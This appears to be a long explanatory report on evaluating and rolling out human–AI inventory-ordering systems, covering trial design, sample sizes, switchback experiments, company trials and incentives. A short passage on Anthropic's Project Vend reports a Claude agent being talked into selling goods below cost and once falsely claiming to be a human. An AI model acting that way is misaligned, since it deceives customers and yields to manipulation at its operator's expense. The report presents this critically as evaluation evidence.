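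Baek and colleagues' benchmark includes demand shifts and lost orders, but not bad data or outages, when a firm most needs its staff. During an outage, people who normally use the system have to work without it. The Dutch experiment included a mild version of this situation, because 39 players had the advice in game 2 but not in game 3. Their scores rose by 2.5 points from game 1 to game 3, compared with 2.9 for players who never had the advice, a difference that could easily be chance. But one game with advice is too short for skills to fade. A more realistic test would be to turn the system off for planners who have relied on it for months.

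When testing a human–AI pair, it also matters who catches the problem. If the software orders 2,400 units because someone entered 100 cases of 24 as single units, the firm should record whether the software, the planner, or nobody stopped the order. Testers should not tell the planner about the fault beforehand, because a planner who expects one will look much harder than usual.

### Is the pair ready?

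Defence and engineering organisations have tried to base formal judgements of readiness on such tests. *Should you Rely on That AI?* is a report on a January 2021 workshop from ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory for intelligence and security. It urges testers to evaluate the person and the machine as one system, under the conditions in which people will use it. It favours simulated operators as a cheap way to explore unusual situations, but says they should never completely replace tests with real operators.

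The best-known scale for rating how ready a system is for its users is the Human Readiness Levels, a US standard from 2021. Its nine levels run from basic research (1 to 3) through demonstrations (4 to 6) to full testing and monitored use (7 to 9). It complements an older scale that rates only the technology.

In *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems*, Yalim and Handley (2025) adapt the standard to AI by requiring a project to pass a technical and a social check at each level. Their example is a model that ranks maintenance jobs using written records of failures. To leave level 4, the model must reach its performance targets, and maintenance staff must have tried part of the task with an early prototype. For an ordering system, a firm might require that forecasts stay within a set error and that planners can tell from the screen whether the forecast already includes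 a promotion.

This prevents the common mistake of finishing the software before asking about its users. But a readiness level mainly measures how much design and testing a team has completed. The planner who always goes halfway could take part in every required test and understand the screen perfectly, and the firm would still earn more by using the software alone. Yalim and Handley illustrate their method with one example and do not show that projects with higher levels perform better. A firm therefore needs the three-way comparison of results as well as the checklist.

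The National Academies note that researchers have produced many competing questionnaires to measure people's trust and understanding without establishing which are reliable. Testers learn more by asking planners to predict what the software will recommend in a new case, and more still by seeing whether planners override it when it is wrong.

Any judgment of readiness also goes out of date. ARLIS argues that a system that keeps changing could be certified only for the contexts in which it was tested. The National Academies call for testing throughout a system's life because of drift, and recommend tests with users before each software update, especially one that changes what people see or how the system behaves. An approval should therefore name the software version, products and group of users that the tests covered. If the firm replaces the LLM behind its ordering advice, the planners' earlier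 results come from a different human–AI team, even if the screen looks the same.

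## Trials in live operation before full use

Replays, simulations and shadow mode don't change the real supply chain, so nobody has to respond to the new system's decisions. Once those decisions take effect, planners work out which recommendations they can ignore. A supplier that used to get an order for 100 units every week may fill only part of an order for 300 every third week. Customers who notice that prices drop every Thursday start waiting for Thursday. Events that nobody thought to simulate also occur. A firm can limit the damage from such surprises by first letting the system run part of the business while a comparable part carries on as before.

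### What to compare

A trial of a human–AI team can have up to four arms, meaning groups that work under different arrangements.

| Arm | Who sets the order |
|---|---|
| Old process | Planners with the existing software |
| Machine alone | The new software, within guardrails |
| Person with machine | Planners, after seeing the new recommendation |
| Person with restricted overrides | The same, but poorly rated changes wait until the planner gives a reason |

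A firm that runs only the first and third arms will learn whether to install the system, but not whether planners should keep changing its orders.

Planners will want to step in if the software in the machine-alone arm is about to order something absurd, and the firm should let them. But it should keep those products in the results and count the interventions. Dropping the products would leave only cases where the software needed no help.

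The firm also has to choose what to assign to the arms at random.

| Unit | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Product | There are thousands of them | Products compete for customers and shelf space, and one planner may handle several arms |
| Store | Products on the same shelf stay in the same arm | Stores may share a warehouse or a planner |
| Planner | Each person has time to get used to one way of working | There are few planners, and they differ in skill |
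| Week | A single warehouse can serve as its own comparison | Stock and habits carry over from week to week |

If 15 planners order for 300 stores, the trial tests how only 15 people use advice. One unusually good planner could decide the result.

### What to measure, and for how long

The main outcome should be profit after the cost of leftovers and planners' time, and the firm should choose it before the trial begins. Sales are easier to measure but can mislead. In an ordinary week of the ordering example, raising the order from 117 to 147 increases sales by about 2% but cuts profit by about 5%.

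Profit is hard to calculate when nobody knows how many customers left because a product was sold out. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures that Alibaba uses instead. The stockout rate is the share of days that end with the product sold out. Turnover time is the average stock divided by average daily sales, which is roughly how long a unit sits in the warehouse. Any system can improve one of these measures by worsening the other, so a firm has to look at both.

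A short trial mostly measures the changeover. If deliveries take four weeks, nothing the new system orders reaches the shelf until week five. A system set to hold less stock will also order very little at first while existing stock runs down, and that saving happens only once.

### How many stores

Suppose a chain wants to detect a 2% change in weekly profit, and profit typically varies by 20% between store-weeks (one store-week is one week in one store). By the same calculation as for simulation runs, it needs

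store-weeks per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 2)² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the risk of missing a real change at 20%. The leading 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both arms' averages.

This calculation treats every store-week as independent, but a store that does well one week tends to do well the next. If results from any two weeks in the same store have a correlation of 0.1, a ten-week trial needs 1 + (10 - 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many store-weeks. That is about 2,980 store-weeks per arm, or roughly 300 stores. A trial with all four arms would need about 1,200 stores.

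Running the trial for longer helps less and less:

| Weeks per store | Stores per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 |
| 10 | 298 |
| 20 | 228 |
| 52 | 184 |

The trial needs at least 157 stores, however long it lasts. Using past data is often better than extending the trial. If adjusting for each store's earlier profit cuts the variation from 20% to 14%, the number of stores needed roughly halves.

The size of the expected difference matters even more. In the ordering example, the software's order of 117 earns 3.3% more than the planner's usual 100, and a ten-week trial could detect that with about 107 stores per arm. The planner who overrides only for promotions earns about 1% more than the software alone, and detecting that would take about 1,080 stores per arm. Showing that people improve on the software therefore takes a much larger trial than showing that the software works. A trial that finds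 no difference between the machine alone and the person with the machine may have been too small to detect one.

### When to stop

Managers who watch a trial's results come in will be tempted to stop as soon as the results look good. Suppose a firm checks a ten-week trial every two weeks and stops the first time the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the two systems are equally good, the firm has about a 14% chance of declaring a winner. It can reduce this to 5% by requiring a significance level of about 1.6% at each of the five checks, or it can test only once, at the end.

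Rules for stopping because of harm should work faster, but they have to allow for chance. An order of 117 sells out in one week in five by design. With 300 stores, two or three will sell out three weeks running by chance, so three sell-outs in one store are weak grounds for ending the trial. But an order for 2,400 units of a product that sells 100 a week should be halted immediately, whatever the averages are.

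### When one arm affects another

Interference means that a change in one part of an experiment alters results in another. Suppose a warehouse receives 200 units a week for two stores, and each store could sell 120. Under the old process, each store orders and sells 100. In the trial, one store uses the new system, orders 120 and gets all of them because its order arrives first. The other store gets the remaining 80.

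The firm still sells 200 units in total, but the store using the new system sells 120 and the other sells 80, so the new system appears to increase sales by 50%. If both stores used it, each would sell 100 again.

Shared vehicles and staff cause similar problems, because one store's urgent delivery can delay another's. Interference can also hide a real benefit. If the software takes over half of a planner's products, the planner has more time for the other half, so the comparison group improves as well.

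A cluster trial reduces interference by assigning whole groups that share resources, such as a warehouse and all the stores it supplies. But it needs more stores, because stores in the same area tend to have good and bad months together. Suppose each warehouse supplies 30 stores, and the ten-week averages of stores in the same area have a correlation of 0.05. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, from about 300 stores per arm to about 730. The trial would then need 25 warehouses per arm, or 50 in total, which few firms have.

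### Turning the system on and off

A firm with only a few warehouses can run a switchback trial, which turns a system on and off over time in the same place, so that everyone who shares the stock or the vehicles is under the same system at any moment. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists the delivery company DoorDash and the ride-hailing company Lyft among the firms that have used this method. Bojinov and Shephard used it in 2019 to compare algorithms with human traders at executing large financial trades, according to *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020).

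Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao name imprecision and carry-over among the challenges of switchback experiments. Results tend to be imprecise because precision depends on the number of assignments, and one warehouse that can switch every week gives only 26 in half a year, however many products it holds. Carry-over means that one period's decisions affect results in the next.

To see how much carry-over can distort a trial, suppose a new system earns 10 a week more than the old one, but its effects take a week to show up in profit. The table shows the extra profit a trial would record.

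| Schedule | Weeks with system on | Weeks with system off | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch every week | 0 | 10 | -10 |
| Switch every four weeks | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Switch every four weeks, ignore the first week after each switch | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Switching systems every week attributes all of the new system's effects to the old one. Longer periods reduce this error, and excluding the first week after each switch removes it. But longer periods leave the firm with far fewer assignments, and the exclusion discards a quarter of its data.

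Researchers call the ignored weeks a burn-in period. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) works out how much a burn-in helps when carry-over fades gradually. Without one, the error in a single location shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of the trial's length, so halving the error takes a trial at least eight times as long. With a suitable burn-in, a trial a little over four times as long is enough.

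The right period length depends on how long effects last, which the firm may not know. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao propose estimating this with a series of switchback experiments. They show that if the firm gets the duration wrong, their estimates of the effect are still valid but slightly less certain. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* uses a firm's earlier experiments to choose the schedule. Its best design varied the period lengths at random and made them, on average, twice as long as in the usual fixed schedule. This cut the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the estimate and the true effect, by 33%.

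Switchbacks suit routing and dispatch better than ordering, because a driver's route has little effect the following week, whereas a product with a four-week delivery time would need a burn-in of more than a month. Effects also carry over through people. A planner remembers the software's forecast from last week, and may need longer than any practical switchback period to learn when to trust the software. In a trial of planners with advice, it is therefore usually better to keep each person under one arrangement throughout.

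### Inventory trials at JD.com and Amazon

The best-known trials of ordering systems compare one piece of software with another. They are useful mainly as lessons in design.

*A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* (Qi, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to set orders directly from the data, without a separate forecast. JD.com tried it on 1,052 products for about a month from 30 March 2020. Total inventory cost was 40% lower than for similar products under the existing system. Marketing and retail staff had volunteered the test products, so they were not a random sample. In the previous month, when both groups used the old system, costs for the volunteered products were already 6% lower. After allowing for that difference, the reduction is still about 37%, so the choice of products explains little of the gain.

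The results of a newer JD.com trial depended more on the comparison used. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, tested a model that first learns from the decisions of a conventional optimisation method and then improves by trial and error. In September 2025 the model ordered 331 snack products for JD.com's distribution centres. The table compares these products with similar ones under the old system, first directly and then after subtracting the difference that already existed in September 2024.

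| Measure | Direct comparison | Allowing for the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover time | -5.27 days | -4.07 days |
| Share of days in stock | +2.29 points | +0.47 points |
| Holding cost | -30% | About -15% |

Most of the apparent improvement in availability already existed a year before the new system arrived. Over the year, holding costs rose by 3.7% for the products in the trial and by 22.05% for the others, so the trial products' costs were about 15% lower than they would otherwise have been. Zhao and colleagues describe the gains as causal. That claim is too strong because managers picked the products for the trial, but the reduction in stock is large enough to be convincing.

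The managers also favoured products whose orders people rarely changed, so that overrides would not obscure the comparison. The trial therefore shows little about how planners would work with the model. An earlier offline test suggests they could help during major promotions. The model's decisions were too cautious during one such promotion, and further training on a small set of experts' decisions raised its cost saving from 9.9% to 11.2%.

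In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) trained an ordering system on a simulator built from past data. They then tested it at Amazon on 10,000 products, using random assignment. The trial ran for 26 weeks, long enough for deliveries to arrive and starting stock to run down. Stock fell by 12%, give or take 6 percentage points, and revenue did not change detectably.

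That result is worthwhile, but the simulation had predicted a different one. In the simulation, the new system earned about a fifth more than a standard stock formula, measured as sales revenue minus the cost of stock bought. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* that the live trial found no significant difference on this measure. Suppliers in the simulation always delivered in full, whereas real suppliers might send 75 units of an order for 100 or spread one order over several shipments.

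Andaz and colleagues built these habits into a new simulator and checked it against the first trial. Its estimate of the effect on stock was consistent with the trial's result. They then trained a new ordering system on the simulator and ran two more randomised trials, each lasting several months. Earnings rose by 3.5% in one and 2.7% in the other. The same system had gained 17.8% in simulation, though against a simpler formula than the one Amazon was using. In the last trial they had expected stock to stay about the same, but it rose by 3.3%. A live trial therefore also tests the simulator, and a firm that uses the results to improve the simulator will get better predictions next time.

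### Trials of language-model agents

Randomised live trials of LLM agents are easier to find in customer service and sales than in ordering. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes a sales trial on 100 websites between 1 May and 30 September 2026. The trial randomly assigned visitors to arms that included a sales agent called Javo, an agent running on a leading general-purpose model, and no agent.

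Both agents had the same chat window, greeting, tools and instructions, and the same filter checked prices and discounts before customers saw them. Any difference between the agents should therefore come from the models. Firms often change the model, the screen and the rules at once, and then cannot tell which change mattered.

The trial tested whether having an agent helped by comparing revenue per visitor, including visitors who never opened the chat. Comparing only those who used it with those who didn't would be misleading, because people who ask questions are often about to buy anyway. Similarly, if the recommendations planners accept earn more than the ones they override, the reason may be that planners override on difficult products.

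An ordering agent would be harder to test this way because two orders can compete for the same stock, whereas one website visitor seldom affects another.

Reports on agents that plan or run a business are much less conclusive. JD.com has deployed an LLM agent that breaks down a planner's request, uses or creates tools to answer it, and returns a report with evidence. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning*, present this as proof that such agents are feasible, but it does not show that they improve plans.

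In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of its Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase the agent was good at finding suppliers but lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. It also once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded it would not hire the agent for the job. By December 2025 the shop was making a profit with newer models and better tools, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that manipulation and legal mistakes were still problems.

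The project had one shop and no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the recovery came from the models and how much from the tools. It did expose behaviour that a replay of past sales could not have revealed, because past customers had no agent they could persuade to give them a discount.

### Widening and narrowing the machine's authority

After a successful trial on 300 stores, a firm can still extend the AI to the others in stages. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* recommends gradual roll-outs in which the AI runs alongside the existing process before replacing it. Alibaba's expansion of an ordering system on Tmall, its online shopping platform, shows both the benefits and a weakness of this approach. Xie and colleagues report how the company judged each stage.

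| Date | Products under the new system | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of international products | The other 90%, before and after | Turnover time down 9.53 days, stockout rate down 0.83% |
| April 2025 | All international and 87% of domestic products | A simulation of the old system in the same month | Turnover time down 1 day (international) and 2 days (domestic), no clear change in stockouts |
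| July–August 2025 | International products | The same months in 2024 | Turnover time down 20% |

By October 2025 the system controlled all of the more than one million product-warehouse combinations. Alibaba estimates that the system reduced stock by 350 million yuan, about 7%, and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

For international products, the gain fell from more than nine days in the pilot to one day afterwards, because Alibaba had picked problem products to test. These had the most room for improvement, and some would probably have recovered anyway. Testing a random 10% of products would have given a much better forecast of the later gain.

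The comparisons also got weaker as the stakes grew. Once every international product was on the new system, Alibaba could compare it only with a simulation and the previous year, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that much else could have changed over the year. The company aims to retrain the system about every six weeks, so the version in use is not exactly the one tested in the pilot.

A firm can avoid this problem with a holdout, a small random group that stays on the old arrangement. A chain of 3,000 stores that holds out about 160 can detect a 2% difference over ten weeks as reliably as a trial with 300 stores in each arm. The chain gives up a little profit in those stores but learns whether the system is still worth having.

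The evidence a firm needs before giving the machine more authority depends on what it would give up. Before it stops requiring planners to approve orders, it needs to know that the machine alone does about as well as planners with the machine. The firm should decide what loss of profit it could accept in return for the planners' time, say 1%, and remove the approval step only if the whole confidence interval for the change in profit lies above -1%. An interval from -0.6% to +1.8% meets this test, but with one from -4% to +5% the firm needs more data. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small trial will nearly always produce one.

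Average results are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. If a pilot of 1,000 orders produces no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, which would mean 3,000 serious errors in a million orders. Limits on order size should therefore stay in place long after planners stop checking individual orders.

A business can also widen the software's authority for some decisions and not others. David Vallejo of the software company SAP told TechTarget that many low-impact decisions can already be made without people, but that businesses still want a person to approve those that involve several companies or affect promises to customers. Trial results can help define more precisely which decisions need approval. If overrides raise profit only on new products, planners should keep approving orders for those products and leave the rest to the software.

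Some findings should narrow the machine's authority again:

| What the firm finds | Response |
|---|---|
| The gain over the holdout shrinks over several weeks | Bring back approval for the products affected, and look for drift |
| Planners' overrides turn out to be right more often than in the trial | Ask what they know, add it to the data, and allow more overrides meanwhile |
| Orders hit the guardrails much more often | Check the data before the next orders go out |
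| A supplier fails, or demand moves outside the range seen in the trial | Hand the affected products to planners immediately |
| The firm changes the model or the planners' screen | Return to the previous stage until a short trial confirms the earlier result |

*Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* warns that automated ordering works well in steady conditions but poorly during disruptions, and that models can get worse without anyone noticing. Someone must therefore be responsible for watching for signs of either problem and have the authority to act on them.

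Narrowing the software's role should take less evidence than widening it, because a false alarm usually does little harm. In the ordering example, a planner who takes over needlessly and orders 100 instead of 117 loses 12 a week. If average demand really has jumped to 140 and the software is still ordering 117, a planner who takes over and orders correctly gains 70. Taking control back is therefore worthwhile if the alarm is right more than about one time in seven.

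## Fitting the combination to a firm's routines and incentives

A trial measures the software together with the people, pay and rules of the firm that ran the trial, so another firm with the same software may get a different result. In an experiment reported by Wiles, for example, managers checked identical drafts for errors. Some were told the drafts came from an "AI employee" and others that they came from an AI tool. Among managers whose organisations already listed AI on the organisation chart, those given the "employee" label caught 16% fewer errors and asked for further review 44% more often. Among the other managers, there was little sign that the label mattered.

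### One forecast through a monthly cycle

Many firms plan in a monthly cycle called sales and operations planning. IBF's *What Is Sales and Operations Planning (S&OP)?* describes it as a way to get every department working from the same assumptions. Advance School's *Sales and Operations Real Management Process* lists five classic steps, and the table applies them to one product at an imaginary firm.

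| Step | What happens to the number | Who can change it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | The software forecasts sales of 1,000 | The demand planner, by correcting the data | The demand planner |
| Demand planning | Sales staff expect a promotion and raise the forecast to 1,200 | Sales and marketing | The head of sales |
| Supply planning | The factory can make only 1,100 | Operations | The head of operations |
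| Preparatory meeting | Finance checks 1,100 against the budget and accepts it | The departments together | Nobody in particular |
| Executive meeting | The executives approve 1,100 | The executives | The executives, at least on paper |

Customers then buy 1,020 units. The software's forecast was out by 20, the sales department's by 180 and the approved plan by 80. If the firm keeps only the approved figure, nobody will find out that the software came closest. The 2024 guide *Preparing for an Effective Demand Review* recommends technology that tracks each person's part in each stage, which would preserve all three numbers. It also recommends that everyone see the same record of past performance.

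Sales staff in this firm change a forecast early in the month. If software also plans production, it will use their figure of 1,200 as given and may add spare stock. This differs from a firm where planners change the final order, although both firms might report that "people can override the system".

The person who changes the number may not answer for the result. Plex's *Implementing Sales and Operations Planning* calls for salespeople to explain gaps between forecast and actual sales, and for the head of operations to account for stock at the executive meeting. In the example, the 80 unsold units appear in the operations department's figures, although the sales department asked for them. In a dissertation on forecasting in firms, Protzner identifies unclear ownership of the forecast and diffused responsibility as obstacles to accuracy.

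### Pay that pulls the number up or down

Members of a forecasting team bring their own knowledge to the meeting and also their own incentives, as Önkal, Lawrence and Sayım (2010) note. In the ordering example, the best order for the firm is 117. Suppose a sales manager receives 20 cents for each unit sold and loses 1 cent for each unit left over. By the same arithmetic as before, this manager wants enough stock to cover demand in

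0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) = 95% of weeks,

which means an order of about 133. A warehouse manager who gains 1 cent per sale and loses 2 cents per leftover wants to cover demand in only a third of weeks, and prefers an order of 91.

The firm loses about 7 a week if the sales manager decides and about 29 if the warehouse manager does. These losses could occur even if both managers understand demand perfectly, in which case neither training nor a better forecast would help. A bonus of 4 cents per sale with a deduction of 1 cent per leftover would make 117 the best order for either manager.

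Paying for accuracy seems to reduce optimism, at least while the payment lasts. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 firms for quarterly sales forecasts and compared the forecasts with actual revenue. They were inaccurate and too optimistic. In randomised experiments, higher rewards for accuracy reduced the optimism, but training in forecasting had no effect. None of the improvements carried over to later rounds of the survey, so a firm that wants honest forecasts probably has to keep rewarding accuracy.

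Pay can also change how much people rely on software. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviews experiments in which people followed algorithmic advice more under performance pay or a tournament than under fixed pay. It also covers studies in which managers overrode algorithms to pursue their own aims, and conflicts of interest kept retail workers from following advice. A firm that pays a flat salary therefore can't reliably predict its adherence rate from that of a firm that pays bonuses.

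### Approval in large batches

A hotel that sets prices for ten room types over the next 90 nights has 900 prices to review, which takes five hours at 20 seconds each. University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* reports that hotel managers found it difficult to adjust prices because there were so many recommendations. A manager who leaves a price alone may agree with it or may lack the time to review it. High adherence in this hotel is therefore little guide to adherence at a firm whose planners consider 20 orders a week.

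Approval screens can make the problem worse. Suppose a planner must approve or reject 200 orders as a single batch and knows about a promotion that affects one of them. Correcting that order is worth at most 40. Rejecting the batch and ordering 100 of each of the other 199 products by hand would cost about 2,400. It makes sense for the planner to approve everything, so the firm never gets the planner's information about the promotion.

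Even with individual approval, checking has to be worth the planner's effort. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes what Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which motivating people to check an AI can cost more as the AI becomes more reliable (Knowledge at Wharton). Suppose checking an order takes effort worth 0.50 to the planner, who gets a bonus for each error caught. The bonus has to be at least 25 if one order in 50 is wrong, and at least 500 if one in 1,000 is wrong. If a firm upgrades its software but leaves the bonus at 25, its planners may stop checking.

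### Rules that staff know and the data lack

*Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* lists "tribal knowledge" among the persistent bottlenecks when firms install AI. These are unrecorded working rules that experienced staff know, such as which supplier closes in August. The paper also distinguishes hard constraints, which a plan must obey, from soft ones, which people can bend with some penalty. Store managers who edit rotas, for example, sometimes treat employees' recorded availability as negotiable.

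Suppose the software may order no more than 110 units because that is the stockroom's official capacity. Staff know that more will fit in the corridor, at an extra handling cost of 0.50 per unit. Enforcing the limit costs almost nothing in an ordinary week, but about 44 in the promotion week. If a charge of 0.50 for each unit above 110 replaced the limit, software with data on the promotion would order about 110 units in an ordinary week and 140 for the promotion. This fails if the corridor is a fire exit, so somebody has to establish which limits are flexible before the firm replaces them with charges.

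Showing people the software's reasoning may make them less likely to use what they know. At JD.com, AI-written explanations of forecasts helped managers accept the forecasts, according to the same statement. But *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) identifies a side effect in its title. That knowledge is private information, so a persuasive explanation may lead a planner to drop a useful objection. A firm that copies JD.com's explanations should check whether they reduce overrides based on private information as well as bad overrides.

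### Old software and unfinished preparation

A correct override can lead to excess stock if an old system doesn't report it to the new planning tool. Suppose a planner raises an order from 117 to 147 for a promotion in the company's old purchasing system, and the planning tool never receives the change. When somebody later enters the promotion, the tool calculates that the shop needs 147, still counts 117 as on the way and orders another 30. The shop receives 177, and the planner's correct override looks in the records like part of an expensive mistake.

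*Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* uses "technical debt" for problems such as outdated systems and inconsistent data, and "organizational debt" for missing skills, isolated departments, misaligned incentives and resistance to change. Either kind can keep a successful pilot from spreading through a firm, and fixing one does not remove the other. Firms that used AI agents to prepare quotes and enter orders found that they also had to rethink roles and retrain staff. These accounts come from 42 experienced contributors and do not measure how often each problem stops a project.

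JD.com had cleaned its purchase and supplier data, built a strong team of data scientists and operations researchers, and connected its planning to its warehouse robots. Buying similar software does not give another firm these things.

Staff also have to do unplanned work to make the software useful. MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* describes research by Katherine Kellogg and colleagues on employees who developed AI for use across their organisations. On top of their normal jobs, these employees worked out by trial and error what the AI could do reliably, and reviewed its output with others. The researchers concluded that the biggest obstacle was a lack of organisational support for this work, rather than the technology. A pilot with enthusiastic volunteers can hide how much work is needed, because they may do it in their own time.

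### Who gets the blame

Nikpayam, Kremer and de Véricourt (2024) tested how managers treat people who reject AI advice. In their laboratory experiment, decision-makers received an AI recommendation and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. Managers then set the decision-makers' bonuses. Managers could see all, one or none of the recommendations, depending on the version of the experiment.

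ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice* reports that managers paid people less for going against the AI's recommendation, even when doing so was justified and led to a better outcome. Gaskell's *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* reports that the penalty was especially likely when the decision turned out badly. People who expect this penalty have a reason to follow advice they believe is wrong.

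In the ordering example, suppose the planner is 60% sure that the promotion will go ahead. Overriding gains the firm 40 if it does and loses 19 if it does not, an average gain of about 16. But the planner may get no reward for a successful override and faces an awkward meeting after a failed one, so accepting 117 is the safe choice for the planner, even at 90% confidence in the promotion.

Other experiments found the opposite pressure, against relying on AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. The workers hoped for a contract extension, which depended on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, workers followed it less and performed worse. Irlenbusch also describes a study in which experienced workers were more averse to algorithmic advice because they felt more accountable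 for the consequences of accepting inaccurate advice.

These results are compatible if people do whatever they think will look best to the person judging them. Following the AI can look prudent in one firm and incompetent in another. A dashboard that shows each planner's override rate could therefore lead planners to follow the AI more often in the first firm and less often in the second, even if the quality of its advice stayed the same.

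Accepting advice can also protect people when the advice fails. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), an experiment at a German university, people who had delegated a task to a machine got better rewards after a bad outcome than people who had caused it themselves. A manager who reviews only failed overrides gives employees the same protection, because they don't have to explain why they accepted a bad recommendation.

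Nikpayam and colleagues recommend helping managers evaluate the reasons for an override and setting clear rules for when people may depart from the advice. To do this, a firm could have planners record a reason when they decide, and have managers judge a sample of overrides and acceptances before seeing the outcomes. The laboratory results are better evidence that this pressure exists than of its strength in a firm where a manager has known the planner for years.

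### Firms that changed their routines

A consumer-electronics company rebuilt its planning process to deal with such conflicts. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Making Crowd Wiser*, which calls the company "Leitax", sales, operations and finance had each made their own forecast. *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts* (Oliva and Watson, 2009) describes a new process in which departments exchanged information and had to state the assumptions behind their numbers. Putting an independent group in charge of the process, a separate job from producing the forecast, reduced political conflict enough for the company to keep improving.

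Oliva and Watson separate intentional bias, which comes from incentives and power, from unintentional bias, which comes from gaps in information and procedure. Sharing data can fix unintentional bias but may leave intentional bias unchanged. They also found that the new process created its own biases, so a firm needs to keep reviewing a process after redesigning it. The study predates current AI, but the same departments would discuss a machine forecast in the same meeting.

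A large beverage company tried a different remedy, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2016). It asked each department for a forecast and the reasons for it, averaged the forecasts, and later gave more weight to the departments that had been more accurate. This might discourage departments from exaggerating. Suppose two departments forecast 1,000 and the sales department wants a company forecast of 1,200. With equal weights, it has to submit 1,600. If customers then buy 1,000, the sales department's forecast gets less weight next time. A firm could include the software as another forecaster and weight it by its accuracy in the same way.

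University of Geneva's *Human-Centered AI Enhances Performance Through Tailored Interaction* describes the clearest case involving AI. In a multinational pharmaceutical company, researchers classified employees as "adaptors" or "innovators" and adjusted work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives to suit their ways of thinking. Tailoring improved sales, partly because employees used the AI more. Without tailoring, the AI could reduce sales because it disrupted work and caused conflicts over roles.

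Global HR Community's *Three Things to Know About Implementing Workplace AI Tools* describes what appears to be the same study, which covered 72 sales experts in 12 business units and a system that recommended sales targets. The sample was small, and sales work is less structured than ordering. The company also changed four things together, so another firm cannot tell which one mattered most. Still, the study is good evidence that the same tool can help or harm depending on how a firm organises the work around it.

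### Do planners lose their skill?

A planner who orders 200 products every week makes 10,400 decisions a year. If software passes only 3% of them to the planner, the planner makes 312, nearly all of them unusual. A new planner may never learn what an ordinary week looks like.

There is some evidence that AI helps people who are still learning. Irlenbusch's survey covers a study in which an AI assistant raised customer-support workers' productivity by 15%, with most of the gain going to less experienced and lower-skilled workers. In another study it covers, demand forecasts cut the time taxi drivers spent looking for passengers by 5.3%, again helping the less experienced most. Higher productivity with a tool does not necessarily mean that people have learned anything, since they may just be copying good advice. A third study, more relevant to training, found that AI trainers improved results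 for all students of the board game Go.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites work suggesting that people may gradually lose expertise when they follow incorrect AI advice. It also cites a study in which people who used AI from the start showed less brain activity than people who first worked alone, though brain activity is a very indirect measure of skill. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* warns that gains from AI guidance may level off and workers may come to depend on it unless firms also develop their staff, but it notes that experienced workers sometimes gain as much as novices or more.

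None of these studies followed planners for years after their ordering became automatic. The Go result is encouraging, but it involved a training tool, and ordering software isn't designed to teach. People probably keep the skills they practise and lose some of the others. Forgetting how to calculate spare stock is a problem for a planner who must take over during an outage, but not for one whose only task is to report promotions.

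Practice doesn't have to cost much. If new planners order five products a week without help and always choose 100 instead of 117, the firm loses about 60 a week per planner. If they instead write down an order, compare it with the recommendation and let the software's order go out, the firm loses only time. People probably take the first method more seriously because their orders have real consequences, so a firm might use the second for routine practice and the first occasionally.

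### What to record before borrowing a result

Before relying on another firm's result, a firm should record five facts about itself and try to obtain the same facts about the other.

| Fact | What to record | Why the result may change |
|---|---|---|
| Information held by staff | Share of overrides based on something absent from the data | Without private information, people have less to add |
| Baseline skill | Profit from the current planners and software on comparable products | A tool that helps novices may do little for experts |
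| Incentives | What each person gains or loses from a sale, a leftover and an override | People may change the number to suit their pay or avoid blame |
| Decision frequency | Decisions per person each week, and days until the outcome | Few decisions or slow feedback make it harder to learn when to trust the software |
| Cost of error | Profit per unit sold and cost per unit left over | The same mistake can be cheap in one firm and expensive in another |

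The cost of error alone can reverse a conclusion. Suppose firm A sells the product from the ordering example and firm B sells fresh food at a thin margin. Both face the same demand, and their planners hear the same rumours of promotions, half of which prove true. Each planner adds 30 units after each rumour.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Earned per unit sold | 4 | 1 |
| Lost per unit left over | 1 | 4 |
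| Software's order | 117 | 83 |
| Planner's order | 147 | 113 |
| Effect of the override if the promotion is real | +40 | +19 |
| Effect of the override if it is not | -19 | -40 |
| Average effect when half the rumours are true | +10 | -10 |

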